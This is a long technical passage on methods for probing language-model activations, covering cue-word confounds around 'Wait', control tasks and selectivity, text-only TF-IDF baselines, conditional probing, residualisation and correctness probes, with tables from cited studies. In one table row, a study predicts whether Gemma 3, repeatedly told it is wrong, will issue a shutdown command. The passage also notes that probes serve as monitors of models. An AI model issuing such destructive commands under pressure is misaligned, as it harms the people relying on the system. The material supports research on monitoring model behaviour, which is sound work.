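Paraphrasing can't expose the next-word confound in a probe trained on the token just before "Wait". The first three versions are identical up to the full stop after "12 sides", and so are the model's activations. The probe will give all three the same score, whether it detects a plan to revise or only predicts the next word. Exposing the confound requires comparing states in which the model gave cue words the same probability.

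#### Checking that the meaning survived

A paraphrase of a revision has to preserve the mistake. A model asked to reword the passage might write that the hexagons have 12 sides between them and share one, which leaves 11. That is correct and fluent, but it no longer contains a retraction, so a good backtracking probe should score it low. Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, found the same tendency in an audit of 400 machine-written rewordings of questions. In one, "five pen pals and stopped writing to two" had become "the remaining 3", which gives the result of the subtraction.

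Their audit suggests simple automatic checks for changed numbers, truncated text and duplicates. Thirteen of the 400 rewordings contained a different set of numbers from the original, but all 13 were equivalent to it (for example, "a decade" had become "10 years"), so a rewording with a mismatch should be read before it is rejected. Six rewordings broke off mid-sentence. For 138 of the 200 questions, the two rewordings were the same, and counting both would overstate the evidence.

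In a backtracking test, the researcher should also search each paraphrase to confirm that it has not replaced "Wait" with another cue word, such as "Actually" or "However". Two readers who don't know which version they have should then mark the claim that the passage first makes and the claim that replaces it, and the researcher should drop any passage on which they disagree. The researcher can also cut the text off after each version and ask the model for the answer. If the model gives the answer from before the correction when it reads a paraphrase, it has not used the correction, so a low probe score there is not evidence that the probe depends on the cue word.

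#### Text the model did not write

The model computes the same activations for a given sequence of tokens whether it wrote them or is reading them, apart from small numerical differences. But it might never have written this sequence. Unusual wording can shift activations in ways unrelated to backtracking, and a probe trained on natural traces may handle such text badly. The reworded version that keeps "Wait" gives an estimate of this effect. The researcher should also compare the average probability the model assigns to each token in the two reworded versions, because the one without the cue may be more unusual.

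A deeper difficulty is that someone other than the model decided to make the revision in the edited passage. If a probe detects the model's own decision to change course, a weak response to an outside correction may be correct. A high score on a cue-free paraphrase is therefore more informative than a low one.

One way to avoid both problems is to have the model write the cue-free version. The researcher stops the trace after "12 sides.", sets the probability of every listed cue word to zero for the next sentence, and samples perhaps 50 continuations. Readers then pick out the ones that correct the total. Apart from the ban, the model generates both the wording and any revision itself. If the model had given "Wait" a probability of 90%, all the samples begin with words from the remaining 10%, so they may be less typical of its writing than they look, and many may not revise anything. The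 share that do indicates how much the model's revision depends on being able to write the banned words.

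## Control tasks, selectivity and text-only baselines

Inserting or removing cue words requires new text, and someone has to check every rewrite. Statistical controls reuse existing activations. Some change the labels and retrain the probe, while others compare the probe with a classifier trained only on the text.

### Random labels for every word

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied probes for part-of-speech tagging, which assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 grammatical tags. Probes trained on activations from ELMo, an early language model, were about 97% accurate. ELMo may represent grammar, but because many words nearly always take the same tag, a probe could also reach this accuracy by recovering the word from the activation and applying the tag it had in training.

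A control task measures how far a probe can get by memorising words:

1. List every word type in the corpus. A type is a distinct word, however often it occurs.
2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each type, with common tags more likely.
3. Give every occurrence of a word its type's random tag, whatever the context.
4. Train a new probe of the same design on the same activations with these tags, then test it on other sentences.

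The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the new probe can predict them only by recovering each word and memorising its tag. For words that did not occur in training, it has to guess. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
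| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, activation first compressed to 10 numbers | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear one on real tags, but more than 20 points higher on random tags, which a probe can only memorise. Its high accuracy on the real task is therefore weaker evidence than the linear probe's about what ELMo encodes. Shrinking the hidden layer reduced this problem considerably, but dropout, a common way to restrain probes by randomly switching off parts of them during training, did not.

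Hewitt and Liang also found that the nonlinear probe often wrongly tagged words in singular names as plural, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." They suggest that the probe detected a plural ending and a proper name separately, then combined them. A nonlinear backtracking probe could similarly combine several weak hints about wording into a strong one.

A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The probe evidently recovered words more easily from the first layer, which may explain that layer's small lead in accuracy. Similarly, a researcher who picks the layer with the most accurate backtracking probe could be picking the layer where the cue word is easiest to recover.

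### What control accuracy depends on

The control task was meant to measure the probe's own ability to learn. If it measured only that, the probe should do equally well on it with any activations. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by comparing GPT-2 with a copy with randomly reset weights. They used two ordinary probes and a prompting method that adds a learned prefix to GPT-2's input and reads the tag from its next-token prediction.

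| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity | Random tags, reset GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 35.8% |
| Nonlinear probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 45.7% |
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 7.7% |

Resetting the weights lowered accuracy on the random tags in all three rows, so this accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. Selectivity also ranks prompting last, although prompting seems to learn the least by itself. On the reset model, prompting got 13.1% of the real tags right, barely more than the 12.6% from always choosing the most common tag.

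The objection is sound, but control tasks are still useful for studying cue words, because a researcher worried about "Wait" wants to know how easily a probe can recover a word from an activation. The objection does mean that selectivity is hard to compare between models. If a backtracking probe becomes less selective over training, the probe may have got worse, or the activations may have come to encode words more clearly.

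An alternative changes the activations instead of the labels. Belinkov describes a proposal by Pimentel and colleagues (2020) to apply a control function $c$ to the activation and measure how much information about the label $z$ is lost:

$$\mathcal{G}(z, h, c) = I(z; h) - I(z; c(h))$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For backtracking, $c(h)$ could keep only the probability that the model gives to a cue word. The gain $\mathcal{G}$ would then be how much more information about backtracking the activation contains than that probability does. Belinkov reports that Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) found the two criteria almost equivalent, in theory and in experiments. What one controls for therefore probably matters more than whether one changes the labels or the activations.

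### A control task for backtracking

Belinkov points out that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to use them for whole sentences. Backtracking is a property of a passage, but the next-word confound concerns a single token, so a control task can use that token. The researcher reads the activation just before each sentence, groups the sentences by their first token, and randomly labels each group "yes" or "no". All sentences that open with "Wait", for example, get the same label. The researcher then trains a new probe to predict these labels from the activations.

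A single random draw of labels is not enough, because a few words open a large share of sentences. If "Wait" happens to get "yes" while the other frequent openers get "no", the control task is nearly the same as the real one. Averaging over many draws keeps the result from depending on one such assignment.

Even then, a probe that detects only "Wait" can look selective. Suppose the invented example had 100,000 sentences instead of 1,000, enough for thousands of different tokens to open the sentences without a cue, and that the cue was always "Wait" at the start of the sentence. The probe would still be right on 94% of the sentences.

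Now give every next-token type a random label with even odds. Suppose the control probe learns the labels of "Wait" and other frequent openers, which together begin 40% of the sentences, and guesses on the rest. It scores

$$0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.5 = 70\%$$

The selectivity is 24 points, close to the 26.0 of Hewitt and Liang's linear probe, although this probe detects nothing about revision. Drawing "yes" as the control label at the real rate of 20% would be closer to their procedure. The control probe could then score 88% by answering "no" for any word whose label it had not learned. Selectivity would fall to 6 points but remain positive.

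The control task requires the probe to memorise thousands of separate labels, while the probe can solve the real task almost entirely with one word. High selectivity therefore rules out a probe that succeeds by memorising a large vocabulary, but not one that depends on "Wait".

### Shuffling the labels within each cue word

A better control keeps the link between each opening word and backtracking but removes any other link between the sentences and their labels. The researcher puts all sentences that open with "Wait" in one group, all those that open with "But" in another, and so on, then shuffles the labels within each group. If 82% of the "Wait" sentences are labelled as backtracking before the shuffle, 82% still are afterwards, but which ones is random. A new probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn only how often each opening word goes with backtracking.

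The table applies this to the invented example. The scores are AUCs, so 0.5 is chance. The second probe detects the cue and also has the strategy detector's signal.

| Probe | AUC, real labels | AUC, shuffled within words | Selectivity | AUC among "Wait" sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects only "Wait" | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Detects "Wait" and revision | 0.985 | 0.925 | 0.060 | 0.925 |

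The probe that detects only "Wait" scores the same when the labels are shuffled, so its selectivity is zero. The other probe passes only by a small margin, because the cue alone gives an AUC of 0.925 and leaves at most 0.075 for anything else to add. A probe can therefore respond strongly to revision and still have low selectivity on this control, so the score among "Wait" sentences is more informative.

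If a word opens only one sentence, shuffling labels within its group can't change that sentence's label, so rare openers have to be pooled or dropped. The training and test sets must also be shuffled separately, because moving labels between them would change the label rates in each.

Like a token-matched baseline, this control fixes which word comes next but not how strongly the model predicted it. Sorting the sentences into bands by the model's total probability for cue words, then shuffling within each band, would also control for prediction strength. The bands have to be narrow, or the probe can use the differences in probability within them.

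### Controls for position in the trace

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, ran both kinds of control on reasoning traces, with position rather than the cue word as the possible confound. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to reason through questions from 25 tasks and saved the activations at every token. They then copied each activation into a second run in which the model had to answer without reasoning. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the second run gave the right answer and "failed" if it did not. The label records whether an activation helps the model to answer, not whether the model backtracks.

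A linear probe predicted this label fairly well. But activations from early in a trace recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe might only be estimating how far along the trace it is. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two control probes to check:

- The origin control gives all activations at the same position one random label. This is the equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's random tags.
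- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its real success rate, but which questions succeed becomes random.

| Average over 25 tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| AUC, origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| AUC, within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity, origin | 0.221 | 0.197 |
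| Selectivity, within position | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The origin control shows that a probe can recover some information about position. In the within-position control, the control probes stay close to 0.5, so this information does little to predict the real labels, and position explains only a small part of the original result. Within-position selectivity is positive for all 50 probes, but it is only 0.042 for the weakest, Qwen's probe on a set of questions about causes.

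The order is reversed in the invented "Wait" example, where the within-word control is much stricter than the random-label control. Random labels for words are hard to learn, but each word's real backtracking rate predicts backtracking very well. A researcher who ran only the random-label control would miss the lexical confound.

Neither position control accounts for wording. At token 80, one trace may be stating a result while another is still restating the question, and a probe could use the words to tell them apart. The within-position shuffle also mixes labels across questions, so a probe could outperform its control by recognising signs that a question is easy. A backtracking study has the same confound, because hard problems lead to more backtracking and more "Waits". Shuffling labels only among "Wait" sentences from the same trace would hold both the problem and the word fixed, if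 traces contain enough of these sentences.

Mehrafarin and Konstas split their data by question, so no probe was tested on a trace it had partly seen in training. This matters for backtracking probes too, because neighbouring activations in a trace resemble each other. They also compared each probe's weights with a vector that almost coincides with the difference between the two classes' mean activations. The median cosine similarity was 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen, so the two point in rather different directions. They can differ because a probe can use some of its weights just to cancel noise. So even if a backtracking probe passes a within-word control, a contrastive direction that the same researcher built for steering may still be lexically confounded and needs its own test.

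### Classifiers that see only the text

Another way to judge a probe is to ask how well one could do without activations. A common text-only baseline is a TF-IDF classifier, which represents a text by its words and ignores their order. It weights each word $t$ in a text $d$ by

$$\text{tf-idf}(t, d) = \text{count of } t \text{ in } d \;\times\; \log\frac{N}{n_t}$$

where $N$ is the number of texts and $n_t$ the number that contain $t$. In a set of 1,000 passages, a word found in 900 of them gets a weight of about 0.1 per occurrence, and a word found in 50 gets about 3.0. A logistic classifier then learns which weighted words go with the label. If "Wait" is the best clue, such a classifier will find it.

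Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared probes with text-only methods on nine tasks, mostly using traces from Qwen3-32B. They tried a linear probe, an attention probe (which learns how much weight to give each token) and a probe on sparse autoencoder features. The text-only methods were TF-IDF and GPT-5.2, a language model that read the trace with zero or a few labelled examples. None of the tasks is about backtracking, but several test whether activations predict behaviour better than the text does.

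For most tasks, the reported score is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. Guessing at even odds scores 0.25, and a classifier that is right on 80% of each class scores 0.64. The table gives results on data like the training data and then, where they differ, on a different domain.

| What the classifier had to predict | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether the model will stop thinking within 100 tokens | Probes and TF-IDF far ahead of GPT-5.2 |
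| Whether Gemma 3, repeatedly told that it is wrong, will issue a shutdown command | Linear and autoencoder probes ahead; TF-IDF, GPT-5.2 and the attention probe moderately above chance |
| Whether a trace will raise or lower the confidence that the model later reports | No method above 0.48; all near chance or worse on a new domain |
| Whether the model agreed with a user because of the user's stated view | GPT-5.2 0.825, linear probe 0.809; TF-IDF lost the least on a new domain |
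| Whether the model followed a hint attributed to a professor | GPT-5.2 0.77, linear probe 0.66, TF-IDF 0.65; on a new domain, attention probe 0.67, GPT-5.2 without examples 0.46, TF-IDF 0.40 |
| Whether the answer is unusual for that model | GPT-5.2 ahead of the probes; most methods barely above chance on a new domain |
| Whether the trace is unusually long for that question | GPT-5.2 ahead, with the attention probe about level |
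| How undecided the model is (share of variance explained) | Attention probe 0.42, GPT-5.2 0.25, TF-IDF 0.15; all below zero on new domains |

The ninth task, choosing which sentences to keep in a shortened trace, used other methods.

No method is best on every task, so a probe that beats text on one behaviour may not do so on another. The first task is the closest to backtracking, since it also concerns what the model will do next. Ivanova and colleagues sampled 50 continuations from each partial trace and kept only traces where at least 45 agreed. They also balanced the test set by length and by question, because long traces are more likely to be near their end. The probes trained on other subjects and tested on mathematics all had an AUC above 0.90. GPT-5.2, by contrast, answered "yes" for over 90% of the traces, although the correct answer was "no" for half of them.

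With only 58 test cases, the exact scores are uncertain, but the gap is large. TF-IDF also did well, so the text contained a usable signal that GPT-5.2 missed. A study that compared its probe only with a language-model reader would have wrongly attributed the probe's advantage to the activations. Ivanova and colleagues note that probes and TF-IDF learn from thousands of labelled examples, while the readers get a few at most. A fair text-only baseline for a backtracking probe should therefore be trained on the same labelled examples as the probe.

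The task about agreeing with users suggests another baseline, the model's uncertainty. Ivanova and colleagues interrupted the traces at each sentence and measured how evenly the model's probability was spread over the possible answers. This measure alone gave an AUC of 0.83 on a new domain, competitive with their best methods. Backtracking probes probably need the same check, since Yan and colleagues found that models are less certain just before steps with reflection phrases. A probe that detected only uncertainty might pass a test for cue words and still be wrongly labeled a backtracking probe.

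*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) trained probes to read the state of file locks from Qwen3-8B's activations just before the model, acting as an agent, wrote its next command. The probes had an average balanced accuracy of 0.79, compared with 0.77 for TF-IDF on exactly the text the model had seen. The difference was 1.6 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 3.7, so the paper claims no clear advantage for the probes. Replaying the commands with a symbolic program was more accurate than either. If the study had reported only the probes, their accuracy would have looked like evidence about the model's memory.

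#### Which text the baseline should see

A backtracking probe and its text-only baseline need the same cut-off. If the probe reads the activation at the full stop before "Wait", the baseline should see the trace up to that full stop. A baseline that also sees the next sentence can find "Wait" directly, so it is useful for measuring how far the word determines the label but poor for measuring how well backtracking can be predicted in advance. Researchers can report both baselines separately. Correctness probes also need a text baseline with a matching cut-off.

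A probe can beat the TF-IDF baseline at the earlier cut-off and still be affected by the next-word confound. The model uses billions of weights to predict whether "Wait" comes next, and its activation contains the result, while the baseline has to estimate this from word counts. A probe that detects only the model's prediction of "Wait" could therefore beat TF-IDF by a wide margin.

The model computes its activations from the tokens so far, so anyone with the text and a copy of the model could recompute them. In this sense, activations can never contain more information than the text. A probe's lead over a text-only baseline means that the activations make some information easier for a simple classifier to use. This is useful to know because a monitor has to work with simple classifiers and limited labels.

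### What activations add to a baseline

Two classifiers with the same score may be right about different sentences. In that case, the probe adds something to the baseline even though it doesn't beat it. *Conditional Probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) measures this addition directly. It trains one classifier on the baseline features $B$ alone and another on those features together with the activation $h$, then compares their errors:

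$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, h)$$

Here $Y$ is the label and $\mathcal{V}$ is the permitted family of classifiers, such as linear ones. $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the lowest average loss that any classifier in the family can reach, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the true label. Limiting the family matters because, by the point above, the activation could add nothing if the family were unlimited and $B$ were the full text.

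In the invented example, the entropy of whether a sentence backtracks is 0.72 bits before anything about the sentence is known.

| Detector | Information about backtracking, alone | Information beyond the presence of a cue word |
|---|---|---|
| Cue detector | 0.44 bits | 0 |
| Strategy detector | 0.44 bits | 0.15 bits |

The two detectors are equally accurate and, taken separately, equally informative. When the classifier already has the cue word, the cue detector adds no information, while the strategy detector removes about half of the remaining 0.28 bits of uncertainty.

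Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues conditioned on word embeddings that ignore context, and found that properties such as part of speech were accessible at deeper layers than earlier work had suggested. This agrees with the ELMo result, where the first layer's small lead may have come from information about the word itself.

For backtracking, $B$ should contain every rival explanation the researcher can measure. These could include the next token, the model's probability for a list of cue words, the position in the trace, TF-IDF features of the preceding text and the model's uncertainty about its answer. If adding the activation still lowers the loss on new traces, the activation contains information about backtracking that the classifier could not get from these features.

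A linear classifier can't fit an arbitrary curve to a raw probability. If backtracking becomes common only when the probability of "Wait" exceeds 80%, a classifier given that probability as a single feature will fit the relationship badly. The activation may then seem to add information only because it represents the same prediction in a form that is easier for the classifier to use. Supplying the probability both as log-odds and as a set of bands reduces this risk.

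The test can also underestimate what the activation adds to the baseline. An activation can have several thousand components, while a dataset may have only a few hundred backtracking sentences. A classifier that adds the activation to the baseline's inputs can then overfit and do worse on new traces than the baseline alone. A gain of zero might mean that the activation adds nothing, or that there were too few examples to detect a gain. If the test is repeated with half of the training data and the gain is smaller than with the full set, the full-set figure is probably too low.

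### Regressing out surface features

A researcher can try to remove information about a cue word from the activations instead of adding the word to the baseline. The usual method, residualisation, fits a regression that predicts each activation from surface features, subtracts the prediction and trains a probe on what is left. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses residualisation to challenge the claim that models represent different kinds of reasoning separately.

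Sahoo and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three datasets: LogiQA 2.0 for deductive reasoning, ARC-Challenge for inductive reasoning and αNLI for abductive reasoning. In αNLI, the model picks the hypothesis that best explains two observations. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. They then regressed the activations on each question's dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response. A probe on the residuals scored about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They conclude that format accounted for all of the original separation.

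The regression could hardly have given any other result. Every deductive question came from LogiQA, every inductive one from ARC and every abductive one from αNLI, so the dataset and the label were the same variable under two names. Suppose the activation for question $i$, with reasoning type $y_i$, is

$$h_i = f_{y_i} + g_{y_i} + e_i$$

where $f$ comes from the dataset's format, $g$ is a genuine representation of the type of reasoning, and $e_i$ varies from question to question. Regressing on the dataset estimates the average activation for each one, which is $f + g$, and subtracts all of it. The remainder is roughly $e_i$ whether or not $g$ was there. All three classes then have the same average, and a linear logistic probe trained on classes with identical averages does best with weights of zero. Chance accuracy would follow even if the model had a perfect representation of each kind of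 reasoning.

Sahoo and colleagues concede that including the dataset in the regression may remove genuine signal, and they leave regressing out only option count and length to future work. Their other checks are more informative. A probe for the dataset also scored 100%, which shows that the original probe can't distinguish reasoning from format. The original probe also stayed nearly perfect on LogiQA and ARC alone, which both have four options, so the classes differed in more than the number of options.

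The paper reports that a classifier given only the number of options scores 33.3%, which is puzzling. αNLI was the only dataset with two options, so a classifier that labeled every two-option question abductive and every other question deductive would be right on 500 of 750 questions, or 66.7%.

The evidence supports only the conclusion that this dataset can't separate the two explanations, so the title's claim that linear probes detect format is too strong. The activations also came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so a probe could at most detect a plan to reason in a certain way.

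#### When residualisation works

The same calculation shows what residualisation would do to a backtracking probe. Suppose once more that a cue word adds a vector $c$ to the activation and backtracking adds $s$. Let $\varphi$ be the correlation between the presence of the cue and the backtracking label. After regressing out the cue, the difference between the average backtracking sentence and the average other sentence is

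$$v_{\text{residual}} = (1 - \varphi^2)\, s$$

Residualisation removes the cue vector, as intended, but it also removes part of the behaviour signal. In the invented example, $\varphi^2$ is about 0.67, so only a third of $s$ remains. The remaining signal has the right direction but is weaker and easier to lose in noise. A fall in accuracy after residualisation therefore does not prove that the lost accuracy came from the cue. When $\varphi^2 = 1$, as in the study of reasoning types, residualisation removes all of $s$.

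Including the label in the regression avoids this loss when the two are separable. On the training traces, the researcher fits

$$h_i = a + s\,y_i + c\,k_i + e_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for backtracking and $k_i$ is 1 if there is a cue word, then subtracts only $c\,k_i$ from each activation. In the additive example, this removes the cue and leaves $s$ at full strength. The test traces need no backtracking labels for this step, because the subtraction uses only the cue. The estimate of $c$ depends on sentences where the cue and the behaviour come apart, which are 60 of the 1,000 in the example. If readers have mislabelled many of those, the regression will assign part of the cue's effect to backtracking or the reverse.

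The regression also removes only the effects of the variables it includes. Subtracting a vector for "Wait" leaves the effects of "Hmm", and subtracting a word's average effect leaves the part that varies with context. If the probe is read before the sentence begins, the regression should also include the model's probability for the cue words, since the written word is only a noisy indicator of that probability.

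When a phrase list defines the label, as in *The Value Axis*, $y_i$ and $k_i$ are identical in every sentence. The data then determine only the sum $s + c$, so no regression can separate $s$ from $c$.

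## Probes for verification

"Verification" has two meanings in research on probes. Some researchers want to detect when a model is checking an earlier step, whatever the check finds. Others train correctness probes, which, whether or not the model checks its answer, predict whether that answer is right. The invented lines below, about a rectangle with sides of 7 and 8, show how the two targets can differ.

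| Text | Ideal probe for checking | Ideal correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
| "The area is 56. Let me double-check: 56 / 8 = 7." | High | High |
| "The area is 54. Let me double-check: 50 + 4 = 54." | High | Low |
| "The area is 56, so two of them cover 112." | Low | High |
| "The area is 54, so two of them cover 108." | Low | Low |

Probes for checking and probes for correctness also have different lexical confounds. A checking probe could succeed by detecting "let me double-check". A correctness probe could instead pick up confident or doubtful wording around the answer, such as "which matches the condition" or "but that isn't a whole number".

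In real traces, the two vocabularies overlap. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to sort the reflective steps in mathematics traces into "rethinks", which change the strategy, and "rechecks", which test an earlier result. Rechecks made up about 40% to 58% of Qwen3-8B's reflective steps, and 85% to 95% of rechecks only confirmed the earlier result. "Let me double-check" may therefore often follow a right answer, so a correctness probe could gain accuracy by detecting the phrase.

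These labels concern the act of checking, but they are partly lexical because GPT-5 counted a step as reflective only if it referred explicitly to the model's own reasoning, as in "I should check". A step in which the model substituted its answer back into the equation without saying that it was checking would not count.

Other papers use "verification" to mean assessing correctness. *ReProbe* (2025), for instance, trains a module for "verifying reasoning steps" that estimates the probability that the current step is correct.

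### Predicting whether an intermediate answer is right

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, describe their probe as a test of self-verification, but it too predicts correctness. A reasoning model often reaches several answers before it stops, and they wanted to know whether its activations distinguish the right ones. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Split each trace at the blank lines, and start a new chunk at any paragraph that contains "wait", "double-check", "alternatively", "make sure", "another way", "verify" or "to confirm".
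2. Have Gemini 2.0 Flash extract the answer that each chunk reaches, if there is one, and compare it with the true answer.
3. Merge each chunk that has no answer with the closest chunk that has one.
4. Record the last-layer activation at the chunk's last token, and train a small network to predict whether the answer is right.

The cue words set the boundaries between chunks but are not used to label the chunks. A chunk with a correct answer gets the same label whether the model checked that answer three times or not at all.

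Zhang and colleagues tested six models on three mathematics datasets and one logic dataset, KnowLogic. In many cases the best probe was linear. The table gives AUCs for a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Training data | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on MATH | Tested on AIME | Tested on KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
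| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The probes transfer well between the two easier mathematics datasets, GSM8K and MATH, but poorly from mathematics to logic. The paper states that all AUCs are above 0.7 when probes are trained and tested on the same dataset, but the AUC for KnowLogic is 0.67.

They also measured calibration, which is good if about 80% of the answers that get a probability of 0.8 are right. The expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins by their probability and averages the gaps:

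$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of predictions, $\text{conf}_b$ is the average predicted probability in the bin, and $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of answers in the bin that are right. The error is below 0.1 for most of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, but it is 0.10 for three and between 0.13 and 0.14 for another three, although the paper describes the errors as below 0.1. Calibration is worse on unfamiliar data. The Llama probe trained on MATH has an error of 0.28 on AIME, a set of harder competition problems.

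Good calibration and high accuracy don't guarantee that a probe can tell right answers from wrong ones. For QwQ-32B, the GSM8K probe has an accuracy of 83% and a calibration error of 0.03. But its recall on right answers is 99% and its precision is 83%, so it must label almost every answer as right.

#### Before the model writes the answer

Zhang and colleagues also used the activation at the end of each paragraph within a chunk to predict whether the next answer would be right. For the Llama model on MATH, accuracy peaked at 79%. It was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through the chunk, 10 points lower halfway through and 5 points lower near the end.

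The early accuracies, 65% and 69%, are hard to interpret. In this model's training data, 77% of the chunks contained a right answer, so always predicting "right" might score higher. The AUC, which doesn't reward always predicting "right", also rises as the model gets closer to its answer, which suggests that the activations gradually gain information about the outcome. Some of that information could be about how hard the problem is.

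#### Stopping early

The probe can be used to end the reasoning once it gives an answer a high enough probability of being correct. On MATH, a threshold of 0.85 saved about 24% of the tokens, with an accuracy of 88.2% compared with 88.6% for full traces. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% and kept the accuracy at 88.6%. Stopping after a fixed number of chunks was clearly worse, with an accuracy of about 82.5% compared with 87.4% for the probe at the same number of tokens.

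Zhang and colleagues conclude that models continue to check answers they already encode as right. The saving from stopping early is useful whatever the probe detects, because a classifier that relied only on confident wording could also stop a trace at a good moment. Long and colleagues report a similar saving, up to 20.3%, from detecting the start of a recheck and suppressing it when similar rechecks had rarely found an error. The two methods shorten traces by similar amounts, even though the first predicts correctness and the second detects checking.

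### Whether wording near the answer could explain the result

The third step of Zhang and colleagues' procedure can include a judgment of the answer in the text that precedes the probed activation. Suppose a chunk ends with "so x = 3.5", and the next paragraph is "Wait, x has to be a whole number, so that can't be right." This paragraph gives no new answer, so the procedure may merge it into the previous chunk. The probe would then read an activation that follows an explicit rejection of 3.5. The paper doesn't report how often this happens.

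Reading the last layer also adds a next-word confound. At the end of a chunk, the model is about to either continue reasoning or close the trace. Final answers are right more often than earlier ones, so a high probability of closing the trace suggests a right answer. Knowing only which chunk is last would be a weak clue. The Llama model's MATH traces have about seven chunks each, and I estimate from the paper's totals that a detector using only this clue would have an AUC below 0.6, compared with the probe's 0.84. The exact probability of closing the trace could be a better clue.

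Zhang and colleagues' preprint doesn't report a text-only baseline. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) point out that work on verification had lacked this comparison between activations and text, and they ran it themselves. They trained a linear probe on Qwen2.5-3B to predict whether a trace would end in a wrong answer. After the first reasoning step, the probe had an AUC of 0.787, while a TF-IDF classifier given the text of that step had an AUC of 0.590.

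The difference of about 0.2 is encouraging but not conclusive. The probe's score comes from 89 traces, with a 95% interval from 0.634 to 0.840, while the paper reports a sample size of 200 for the text comparison. The TF-IDF classifier was also given only the first step, whereas the activation reflects the question too, including anything that makes it difficult.

To account for problem difficulty, Yuan and colleagues compared traces for the same problem. On 18 problems that Qwen2.5-3B solved on some attempts but not others, the average predicted probability of an error was 0.481 for wrong traces and 0.278 for right ones. In the one reasoning model they tested, a distilled DeepSeek-R1, wrong traces scored slightly lower than right ones on average over 14 problems, though the difference was not statistically significant. Evidence from non-reasoning models may therefore not apply to the traces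 that Zhang and colleagues studied.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) excludes wording about the answer more directly. It studies a model that passes its state through the same layers several times. It examines responses after 48 tokens and keeps only those in which its detector finds no stated answer. On 412 such responses, 45 of which were eventually wrong, a probe predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.758. But the paper reports that, across questions, the activations do not outperform every method that reads the visible text.

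### One-word answers and held-out proofs

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a model whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. The model could write only "YES" or "NO", which left no room for confident or doubtful wording. They wrote out each of 30 proof structures on 20 topics and made a false version of every true conclusion with a single edit. In each round, they trained the probe on 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one, so memorising a structure could not help.

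The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered "YES" to all 1,200 questions, but the probe still distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUC of 0.964. Since the answer was always the same word, the probe could not have relied on the answer's wording.

Most of the information was already available in the model's next-token scores. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the score for "NO" from the score for "YES":

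$$m = (u_{\text{YES}} - u_{\text{NO}}) \cdot h$$

This margin has the same form and notation as the earlier comparison between "Wait" and "So". It needs no training and had an AUC of 0.887. It was positive for every question, which is why the model always answered "YES", but it was usually larger when the conclusion was valid. Moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the margin and the probe had nearly equal AUCs of 0.980 and 0.989.

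The next-word confound is unusual here because the probability of "YES" is a prediction about a word but also contains much of the model's information about validity. Conditional probing could measure what the probe adds beyond the margin.

#### What a probe can do without the premises

A false conclusion may sound odd, so a probe might detect it from the wording alone. Villuri and colleagues tested for this with a candidate-only probe, which reads activations from a run where the model sees the conclusion but not the premises. They also built a maze task in which an ant follows a list of moves and the model judges a claim about where the ant ends up. Every false position was the true end point of another path, so the claim alone could not reveal whether it was false.

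| Material | AUC with the premises or moves | AUC with the claim only |
|---|---|---|
| All logic conclusions | 0.962 | 0.817 |
| Logic, false conclusions made by swapping roles | 0.915 | 0.592 |
| Maze, two or three moves | 0.704 | 0.500 |
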